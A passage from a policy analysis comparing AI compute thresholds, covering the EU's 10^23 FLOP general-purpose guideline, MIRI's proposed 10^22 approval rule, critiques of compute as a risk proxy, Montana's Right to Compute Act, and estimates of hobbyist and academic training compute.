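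The forecast counts models, and one company can release several in a year, so the number of developers would be smaller. The forecast also differs from the number of models that any one law would cover, because some will be available only in China, and some generate images or video and may not count as general-purpose under the EU's rules. But the data include only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or cost over $1 million to train. Kumar and Manning warn that this leaves out many models well below the frontier, where 10^25 will probably be by 2028.

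None of this brings a hobbyist close to 10^25. The growth does matter for firms just above hobbyists in size. Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing and better methods to bring less wealthy developers within reach of any fixed threshold. They suggest that regulators could raise the threshold if the models it covers prove low-risk.

A threshold could also rise automatically. Kumar and Manning tried a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Regulators' workload would stay roughly level, and small developers would never get closer to the line. But if the largest run went from 10^27 to 10^28, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer than before.

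### Capable models below the line

The main objection to a high line is that a developer can build a capable model without reaching it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because, he said, a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table of laws.

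Work after the main training run widens the gap. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, though it adds little to the total. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European line, might perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability over time. If that amount falls threefold each year, as MIRI assumed, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would have taken less than 4 × 10^24 three years later.

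Supporters of a high line reply that it was never meant to catch everything. Heim and Koessler leave some of the danger from low-compute models to other laws, and Sastry and colleagues accept that small specialised systems, such as military ones, probably need controls not based on compute. Regulators can also change the test. Anthropic wants a government agency to review its criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act already defines a frontier model by what it can do and sets no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

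This reply is convincing for a law like SB 53, where the public goes without a safety report if the law misses a model, and the legislature can lower the line the following year. It doesn't answer MIRI, which fears that the first model a rule misses could cause a catastrophe. In Europe, the regulator can designate models below the line, but this helps only if it finds out about them, and a developer who stays below 10^25 has no duty under the systemic-risk rules to notify anyone.

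## The case for a middle line combined with a test of what the model does

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who releases a general-purpose model in Europe, with lighter duties for models below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission had to decide how small a model could be and still count as general-purpose. In April 2025 it proposed 10^22 FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for its Monitored Threshold. Three months later it settled on 10^23, with an exemption for models that can do only a narrow job. This is the closest any regulator has come to trying a threshold of 10^22.

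### From 10^22 to 10^23

The Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks, without giving a compute figure. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data", but the Act does not specify how much data that is.

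The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, proposed using training compute instead because it combines parameters and data in one number. In its paper for public comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, the office proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. Developers could rebut the presumption with evidence. The AI Office said it chose 10^22 because models with a billion parameters typically used about that much training compute.

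The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), raised the figure to 10^23. Both documents list the models behind the number, without naming them:

| Model | April 2025 list (FLOP) | July 2025 list (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10^21 | Removed |
| Language, 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 | Removed |
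| Language, 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Images, 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Language, 600 million | | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Language, 2.6 billion | | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1.5 billion | | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Language, 2.5 billion | | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1.7 billion | | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1 billion | | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The April list only loosely supported 10^22. Its four models differ in compute by up to a factor of 40, and three of them are above the proposed threshold.

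A footnote in the final guidelines explains the change. Several of the original examples were below 10^23, and academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover, so it removed two and added six language models, all above the new threshold.

That explanation does not cover every model on the list. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is still listed, although it is below 10^23 FLOP and has far more than the billion parameters that the recital mentions. The image model is almost exactly at the threshold. Its figure fell between April and July only because the Commission assumed 50% utilisation instead of 56%, and at 46% it would drop below the threshold.

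Developers of small models had also begun to train them on much more text. The 1.1-billion-parameter model on the April list was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while two of the models added in July were trained on 36 trillion each. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical "as of the time of writing", so the threshold reflects what commercial developers of small models were doing in 2025.

This reasoning isn't about danger, so it can't establish whether 10^22 is low enough for MIRI's purposes, but it does help show who trains models of that size. Training the research model that used 2 × 10^22 FLOP took about 35,000 A100-hours, or three months on 16 chips, which would cost about $14,000 at the price Heim and Koessler estimate. MIRI may be right that hobbyists won't reach 10^22 by accident, but at least one non-commercial group had already chosen to train a model above that level.

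### What the model can produce

A model that passes 10^23 meets the Commission's criterion only if it can also generate language, as text or speech, or turn a text description into images or video. The Commission puts language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video models usually do less, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many different kinds of picture.

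Meeting both conditions still doesn't settle the matter. A model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, whatever its compute. The Commission illustrates this with models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Does it meet the output condition? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes text, after training on a broad range of internet text | Yes | Probably |
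| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Composes songs with lyrics | Yes | No, if it can do little else |

A weather centre can tell from its model's output that it is outside the rules. The developer of a transcription model also has to show that the model can't do much besides transcribing.

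The output condition is also harder to apply mechanically than it looks. The Commission says that a model for sharpening low-resolution images meets the condition but is excluded because it is narrow. As written, though, the condition covers generating images from text, and a sharpening model generates them from other images. The model is excluded on either reading, but a developer applying the written rule would exclude it for failing the output condition rather than for being narrow.

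Coding models are a harder case. In April the AI Office said, as an example, that the developer of a model trained only on code with 10^23 FLOP might rebut the presumption because the model could only write code. The final guidelines count code as text and omit the example. A developer could still argue that coding is a narrow task, but can no longer cite official support.

MIRI's draft has no general exemption for narrow models, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception for it. In the EU, its developer would have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

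### Duties and exemptions

The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also give companies that want to build the model into their products enough information to understand what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. A separate compute threshold applies to people who modify someone else's model.

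These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so a small company could in theory owe far more than it earns. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

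The Act's definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so a university could train a chatbot with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and study it privately without any of these duties. Uploading the model to a public repository can end the exclusion, because the Commission lists this as a way of placing a model on the market.

The Act requires the release to be part of a commercial activity, which can include supplying a product for free. The *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) from FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit research institute, argued that supplying a model without earning anything from it should not normally count as commercial. The Commission did not add that principle to its examples of release, and says each case needs its own assessment. A university that wants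 to share a model therefore has less certainty than one that keeps it in the laboratory.

Companies can't always avoid the rules by keeping a model in-house. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a service it provides to others or that affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies about this.

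Open-source developers have a partial exemption, unless their model has systemic risk. They don't have to write the technical documentation, prepare information for other companies or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, describe its design and use, and let anyone use, change and share it without paying. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing a model doesn't reveal what data went into it.

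A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't meet the conditions, so a university that releases its model only for research could have more paperwork than one that lets companies use it freely. The Commission also considers a developer to be making money from a model if it hosts the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements.

Neither compute threshold appears to have changed in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the Act, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. A guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes and reports that none rolled back a rule already in force. In August, artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^23 as the general-purpose threshold. The Commission could change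 that figure without a new law because it appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission has promised to review when technology or experience requires it.

### A number is easier to check than generality

Some respondents to the 2025 consultation were content with 10^22. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), on behalf of banks and other financial firms, accepted it as high enough for now. But AFME's members were largely worried about being treated as developers when they fine-tuned other companies' models, so their acceptance is weak evidence that 10^22 suits people who train models from scratch. AFME also opposed using compute alone and wanted the Commission to consider how many kinds of input a model accepts and how wide a range of tasks it can do, and to leave out models for well-defined jobs such as credit assessment.

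FIZ Karlsruhe rejected 10^22 as a threshold and said developers would find ways to keep capable models below any such limit. One of its examples, a commercial model said to have about 8 billion parameters, is weak. By the usual formula, a model of that size passes 10^22 after about 200 billion tokens, and the 3.8-billion-parameter model on the Commission's list was trained on 3.3 trillion. The institute has a stronger point about distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a small one that can then do more than its own training compute would suggest.

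The institute preferred to judge models by their risks or by benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. It argued that developers have little reason to deliberately underperform on these tests, because they advertise their scores. If the Commission insisted on compute, the institute wanted two thresholds. Models below a very low one would always be exempt, models above a higher one would always be covered, and regulators would weigh other factors for models in between. Under this plan, hobbyists below the lower threshold would be certain that they were exempt, but a university group between the two thresholds would have very little certainty about whether its model was covered.

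Software companies also asked for a capability test. BSA (2025), their trade association, called the compute threshold arbitrary and said that repeated revisions would make it hard for small firms to plan. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepted compute for now because it gives some legal certainty, but argued that developers should be able to choose a capability test instead.

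The AI Office had already considered benchmarks and thought them too immature to rely on. It wanted a measure that small developers could check easily, and compute meets that need.

Nobody can calculate "significant generality" the way they can calculate training compute. The Commission says it can't provide a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, and its guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, says that the term remains undefined and that companies will have to assess their models closely. Suppose a university trains a model on legal documents with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and it can summarise, translate and answer questions about them. The Commission's examples don't make clear whether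 those are three distinct tasks or one narrow specialism.

Most of this uncertainty falls on developers above the threshold. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP would cost a hobbyist around $100,000 at MIRI's estimate of prices, and below that level the Commission would treat a model as general-purpose only in an exceptional case. Hobbyists can therefore rely on the compute threshold. The vaguer test of what a model does gives larger developers a chance to show that their specialised models are not general-purpose.

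The vaguer test also gives developers a reason to describe their models as narrower than they are. FIZ Karlsruhe points out that further training can sometimes remove a model's built-in restrictions. A chatbot that only discusses train tickets may still have all the abilities of the general model it is built on.

Europe can tolerate some mistakes of this kind because the duties are mostly paperwork and usually begin at release, when the developer can test what the model does. If the university wrongly decides that its legal model is narrow, it may have to write the documents late and could face a fine. MIRI's inspectors would have to decide before training began, from only the code, the data and the developer's plans. They could recognise a weather model from its data, but if a developer presented a general language model as a translation tool, they would have no finished model on which to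 test that claim.

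## The case against regulating by amount of computing

Every threshold from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP uses the amount of computation to decide who has legal duties. Some researchers object that compute is such a poor guide to danger that any threshold will burden harmless work and miss harmful work. A political movement in several American states objects for a different reason: it regards computing as a liberty that governments may restrict only when they can prove they need to.

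### Why compute may be a poor guide to risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a shorter version of the argument, written for policymakers. Both papers dispute the assumptions that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

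Better data can replace compute. If a developer removes duplicates and poor material, the model can learn as much from fewer tokens, and so with less computation. Suppose a developer planned a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and found that half the text added nothing. Training on the other half would produce an equally capable model with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

Hooker also points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

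These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure parameters rather than compute. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. Some of the improvement in small models probably came from extra training, which a FLOP threshold would count. Distillation is harder to catch because the large model uses much of the compute. A rule can still count some of that compute, as the Commission does when a developer privately generates training data.

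Computation spent when people use a model is a bigger problem. A model can reason at length, or produce many answers and keep the best, without adding anything to its training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that works with powers of ten:

effective training compute (exponent) = actual training compute (exponent) + 0.7 × extra computation per answer (exponent)

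A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation for each answer would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (as powers of ten, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk.

Ord warns that many methods of using extra computation stop helping after a point. They also help most in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The user pays for the extra computation every time. The rule of thumb does fit Ruiloba Portilla's test scores. It implies that a model with a tenth of another's training compute needs about 27 times as much computation per answer to match it, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it needed well over ten times as much.

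Counting this computation would create a new problem for ordinary users. Ord observes that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included use would also depend on what people did with them. Someone who downloaded a legal model and left it working on a hard problem for a month might cross a limit that the model's developer never reached. Ord suggests instead keeping 10^26 for most models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would still be far above hobbyist scale, but Ord accepts that it would make the rules more complex and less clear-cut.

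Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show how dangerous the model is, because that also depends on how it is used. Cohere compares a model that searches a historical archive with a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes, where a mistake could hurt someone. It likens compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. Training data and safety training also matter, and safety training can make one model much less dangerous than another with the same FLOP total.

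The separate threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 was both too broad and too narrow. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 10^23 limit sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Galactica-120B could also work with biological sequences but would probably have escaped the lower limit because most of its training data was not biological. A single threshold for all language models has a similar flaw. Each additional language takes more compute, so a developer who serves speakers of many languages reaches the threshold sooner.

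Like MIRI, Hooker doubts that scaling laws can show how much compute is dangerous. MIRI therefore wants a very low threshold, while Hooker concludes that no exact figure has much scientific support. They disagree mostly about what to do while the evidence is missing, and the right choice depends on how bad a mistake could be.

Some of Hooker's complaints are now out of date. Hooker could say in July 2024 that the thresholds excluded almost every model in use, because no public model had passed 10^26 operations and only a handful had passed 10^25. By April 2025, about 30 models had passed the European threshold of 10^25. Hooker also complained that no law explained how to count operations, but the European Commission has since published a method.

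The objection about computation during use has become more serious, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats it alongside the problem of distillation. Hooker's later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, again relies on pairs of models such as Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B, according to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026).

### No threshold, or only a first filter?

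Hooker and Cohere would still let governments use thresholds. Hooker proposes one that moves each year to cover the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for dangerous biological knowledge. Cohere suggests something similar and says its criticisms don't mean compute thresholds are "entirely without merit".

A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models predictable, but it could be worse for small developers than a fixed one. A student can work out before training that a model will use 10^20 FLOP, but nobody can know in advance where it will rank among all the models released that year. The regulator would also need information about models below the threshold to rank them, so developers might have to report models that the present rules don't cover, though ranking only well-known models would avoid most of this.

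Others are more hostile to any threshold. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. His example is a strong objection to a ban but a weak one to a reporting rule, because Biden's executive order would have let the developer train the model after reporting it to the government, while MIRI's draft would forbid training it without a special exception.

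The weight of Hooker's evidence also depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the model only has to be tested, the developer of a harmless one loses some time and money, and can then be released from further duties. If the model is banned, nobody discovers that it was harmless. The claim that compute is a poor proxy is therefore strongest against rules like MIRI's, at least for readers who don't share MIRI's estimate of the danger.

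A filter still misses a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody tests it. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate such models. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written while Biden's order was in force, gives the example of a small model distilled from a large one. Such a model could fall under the EU's rules because of its test results, even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

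Supporters of compute thresholds also argue that capability tests cannot replace them, because developers can test a model only once it at least partly exists. By then someone may have stolen it, or its developer may have begun using it internally. A threshold based on planned compute lets a regulator require security before training starts. Heim and Koessler therefore see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds, and call the debate over which is better "misguided". They also want more research on "effective compute", a measure that adjusts the FLOP total for better methods.

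Capability tests also burden small developers. Without an easy way to decide which models to test, a regulator would have to test every model or rely on developers to identify themselves. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, defended its 10^26 threshold as a clear way to exempt models that existing evidence had shown to be safe, according to ABC News.

Some evidence also suggests that compute works as a filter at any given moment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones but points out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Hooker's example of Llama-3 8B is compatible with this, since it is a newer model beating an older one. The evidence supports a threshold that regulators revise as methods improve more than one they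 leave unchanged for ten years.

Abolishing thresholds might not remove compute from the law. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators could use training compute as a sign of risk under existing laws. Developers would then be judged by the same crude measure without knowing in advance how much compute would be treated as risky.

### A right to compute

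Campaigners for a "right to compute" would object to some thresholds even if compute were an excellent measure of risk. People use computers to write, do research, run businesses and express themselves, so a rule that requires permission to compute can restrict all of these. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, argue that researchers and entrepreneurs should be able to develop AI without a "permission slip" from the government. Under their approach, the state can still punish fraud or other harm, but it has to justify a restriction before imposing it. MIRI's rule requiring approval for runs above 10^22 is a clear example of what these campaigners oppose.

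In April 2025, Montana became the first state to put a right to compute into law. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Its definition covers hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and almost anything else that helps to process information, so it includes a hobbyist's graphics card as well as a company's data centre.

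Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
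- protecting people, especially children, from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances caused by data centre buildings

The list is not exhaustive, so a state could argue that preventing a catastrophe also qualifies. The test applies to state and local government actions, including permits and administrative practices, but the Act does not override federal law.

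Under the Act, anyone who uses an AI system to control a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy if the system makes or heavily influences important decisions. The policy must consider a recognised standard, but they can write it after the system is running. An earlier version of the bill in the Montana Legislature also required a way to disable the AI system, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the Act. Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* (2026) nevertheless describes the shutdown requirement as part of the law.

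Other states have been slower. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills, promotes the idea because it moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists five measures in other states, most based on ALEC's model.

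| State | Measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Law since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Sent for further study in 2026, did not become law |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Out of committee in June 2026, not passed by the House as of August |
| South Carolina | H 4657 | Undecided in April 2026 |
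| Virginia | HB 1521 | Undecided in April 2026 |

A New Hampshire legislative committee voted 17 to 0 against the constitutional amendment, according to the General Court's *Docket of CACR6*. Ohio's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is narrower than Montana's law in that it would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a compute threshold itself.

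Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes the bills, says that no right is absolute and that governments have legitimate reasons to regulate AI, such as protecting children. Zellers also attributes the bills to large technology companies that want to build data centres and sell AI without limits (Route Fifty, *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds*, 2026). The bills do not distinguish between those companies and hobbyists, so they could serve the companies and still protect hobbyists.

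### Would a compute threshold pass Montana's test?

Montana's Act could not block MIRI's agreement if Congress made the agreement federal law. But if Montana itself required approval for every training run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would struggle to show under the Act that the rule was necessary. It could easily name a compelling interest, since preventing a catastrophe would surely count. However, MIRI's own commentary describes models at that level as apparently harmless so far, and its case for supervising them depends largely on what people might achieve later with better methods.

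The state would find it just as difficult to show that the rule is narrowly tailored. It could exempt models that do only one job, as the EU does, or ask for notice instead of requiring approval. A court would want to know why those milder rules weren't enough for a hospital's scan-reading model or a small university chatbot. On present evidence, the 10^22 approval rule would probably fail.

MIRI could fairly reply that putting the burden of proof on the government is unsuited to the danger MIRI fears. If the first convincing proof is the catastrophe itself, a government that must wait for proof will act too late. Placing the burden there makes most sense when the government can correct a mistake afterwards.

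A rule at 10^26 has a better chance, but much depends on what it requires. A law like California's SB 53, which asks developers to publish information and report serious incidents, might not count as a restriction on using computers at all. If it did, the state could argue that the duty is light for any developer that can afford such a run, and that the developer alone has much of the information. A requirement for approval at 10^26 would be harder to defend. The state would have to show why danger justifies prior approval at that level, and Hooker's criticism that governments never justified the figure would help a challenger. The challenger could also point to DeepSeek-R1, which took about a twenty-fifth of that compute, and ask how well the rule protects the public from capable models.

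## How much computing hobbyists, students and small labs use

MIRI claims that hobbyists will stay clear of 10^22 FLOP, but gives no figures for what hobbyists train. No survey of hobbyists seems to exist, but many publish the details of their projects, and researchers have surveyed academics. The table lists some published projects alongside the time that common machines need to reach 10^22 FLOP. The last row is TinyLlama, a small language model from a Singapore university, described in *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

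| Training run | Hardware | Time | Cost | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1 gaming card (RTX 5090) | 1.6 hours | $1 | 5 × 10^17 |
| nanochat model as good as GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 | 4 × 10^19 |
| A hobbyist's nanochat model | 8 H100s | 10.5 hours (projected) | $250 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Karpathy's larger nanochat model | 8 H100s | 33 hours | $800 | 4.3 × 10^20 |
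| Any model, on one gaming card | 1 RTX 5090 | 3.8 years | $24,000 | 10^22 |
| Any model, on a desktop with several cards | 4 RTX 5090s | 11 months | $24,000 | 10^22 |
| Any model, on one data-centre chip | 1 H100 | 292 days | $27,500 | 10^22 |
| Any model, on a rented server | 8 H100s | 37 days | $27,500 | 10^22 |
| TinyLlama | 16 A100s | 90 days | $67,000 | 2 × 10^22 |

The nanochat times and costs come from the people who trained or planned the models. The fine-tuning row and the four "any model" rows assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Where nobody reported a cost, the table uses median rental prices for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

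### What it takes to reach 10^22

The rented server's 37 days come to about 7,000 chip-hours, and hourly prices vary a lot. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the run would cost about $19,000. It would cost $27,500 at the median advertised price of $3.92 that Sarı gives, and $42,000 at Amazon's price of $5.97, which IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists. Karpathy's larger run, which was priced at about $3 per chip-hour, would cost over $1,000 at the November median.

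MIRI's estimate of about $10,000 still holds for someone who rents B200 chips and trains with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. With those settings, a B200 is nearly six times as fast as the H100 in the table and costs about twice as much per hour. Hobbyists can use 8-bit numbers too, and a list on Mintlify of the fastest nanochat runs includes one that used them.

An RTX 5090, one of the fastest gaming cards, performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. Renting enough of them to reach 10^22 operations costs nearly as much as renting H100s. Someone who already owns one pays only for electricity, but the card would take 3.8 years to reach that total. It would use about 19,000 kilowatt-hours in that time, which costs around $3,000 at typical American prices. The main obstacle at home is therefore time. Four cards would cut the wait to 11 months,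 but together they draw about 2.3 kilowatts, more than an ordinary American wall socket can supply.

Fine-tuning at home uses far less compute. The 10 million tokens in the table are about as much text as 75 novels, and the run finishes in an evening. To reach 10^22, a hobbyist would have to train the same model on about 200 billion tokens, 20,000 times as much. Most home fine-tuning uses even less compute than these figures imply, because hobbyists usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which saves about a third of the arithmetic.

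### What hobbyists train from scratch

*Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025) presented Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, as a sign that AI could be small and cheap. The $100 paid for four hours on a rented server with eight H100s. Training for twelve hours produced a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. By January 2026, improvements to the software let Karpathy match GPT-2 in 3.04 hours for $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The record on Mintlify's list is 2.76 hours.

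OpenAI's original GPT-2 run in 2019 used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week and cost about $43,000. At 40% utilisation that is roughly 10^21 FLOP, so even a professional laboratory's model used only a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold. Reproducing GPT-2 now takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and that number keeps falling as methods improve, so a hobbyist with a fixed goal moves further below the threshold each year. Hobbyists with a fixed budget may well use the savings to train something bigger, so they don't move further below it.

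The hobbyist in the table, who posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face about a nanochat run, planned to spend $250, which buys just over 1% of 10^22. People can also train these models without renting hardware. NVIDIA publishes instructions for running nanochat on two of its small desktop machines, which takes up to five days. If five days produces a model like the smallest in Karpathy's project, the two machines would need about three and a half years to reach 10^22.

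These examples can't show how much compute the most ambitious hobbyists use. Karpathy designed nanochat to be cheap, so projects built on it are bound to look small, and people who spend a lot may not write about it. Reaching 10^22 costs about as much as a new car, and some people spend that much on a hobby. A sponsored group could reach it more easily, since a donation of 7,000 H100-hours from a cloud company would be enough.

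### A small team that passed 10^22

Zhang and three colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to see what happens when a small model trains on far more text than the usual formulas recommend. They trained its first version on 3 trillion tokens by going through about 950 billion tokens of text and computer code roughly three times. They used 16 A100s, each processing 24,000 tokens per second. At that speed the run takes 90 days, which matches the figure in *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), and it would have passed 10^22 floating-point operations after about 45 days.

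Renting the chips at November 2026 prices would cost about $67,000, far more than the $14,000 that Heim and Koessler's price per FLOP implies. A100s are now an expensive way to train, because an A100 rents for half the price of an H100 but runs at less than a third of the speed.

The team trained in public and found faults in its software during the run, including one in how it loaded data. It then trained a new version from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, using 64 A100s and help from Singapore's national supercomputing centre. The new version had three variants, one for general use, one for mathematics and code, and one for Chinese. All three shared a first stage of 1.5 trillion tokens, which used 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and each used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Including the first model, this small group trained four models above MIRI's lower threshold.

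Zhang and colleagues used this much compute deliberately. They chose the number of tokens in advance, and a three-month run leaves plenty of time to work out how much compute it is using. But under MIRI's draft, they would have needed approval to train a model that answered about a quarter of the questions correctly on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is what guessing would achieve.

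The first version also shows that a project can stay within one of the draft's two limits and exceed the other. Sixteen A100s are equal to about five H100s, well within the 16 that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. The team could have owned its chips without telling anyone, but it would still have needed permission for the run. The 64 chips it used later are equal to about 20 H100s, so they would have had to be in a monitored facility.

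### What academics have

The best-known evidence on academic computing is *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which reports an April 2024 survey of what AI researchers could use for a single project. The 50 respondents, mostly PhD students, came from 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. The most common types were the A100, the A6000 (a workstation card) and the RTX 3090, an older gaming card with a third of the RTX 5090's speed. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting.

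Four A100s running for a week perform about 3 × 10^20 operations, which is 3% of 10^22. Sixteen would reach about 12% in the same time. Most respondents were therefore well below 10^22, but two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. Most used their chips to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 17% trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

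Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long such hardware would take to reproduce existing models. They timed a few training steps on each set of chips, looked for the fastest software settings, and multiplied up to the full run. One of the models was Pythia-6.9B, from a non-profit research group. Models in the Pythia series trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Mini-Giants* (2023), so this one took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and makes a good test of MIRI's threshold. With eight chips, the estimated times were:

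- 32 days on H100s
- 77 days on A100s
- 264 days on A6000s
- 1,250 days on RTX 3090s

The H100s exceeded the 40% utilisation assumed in the table, while the gaming cards reached only about 20%. A gaming card has too little memory for a model of this size, so the software has to divide the model between cards and keep moving the pieces around. The model wouldn't run on a single RTX 3090. This makes home users who train a large model even less likely to cross a threshold by mistake, but it doesn't help those who train a small one on a lot of text, as the TinyLlama team did.

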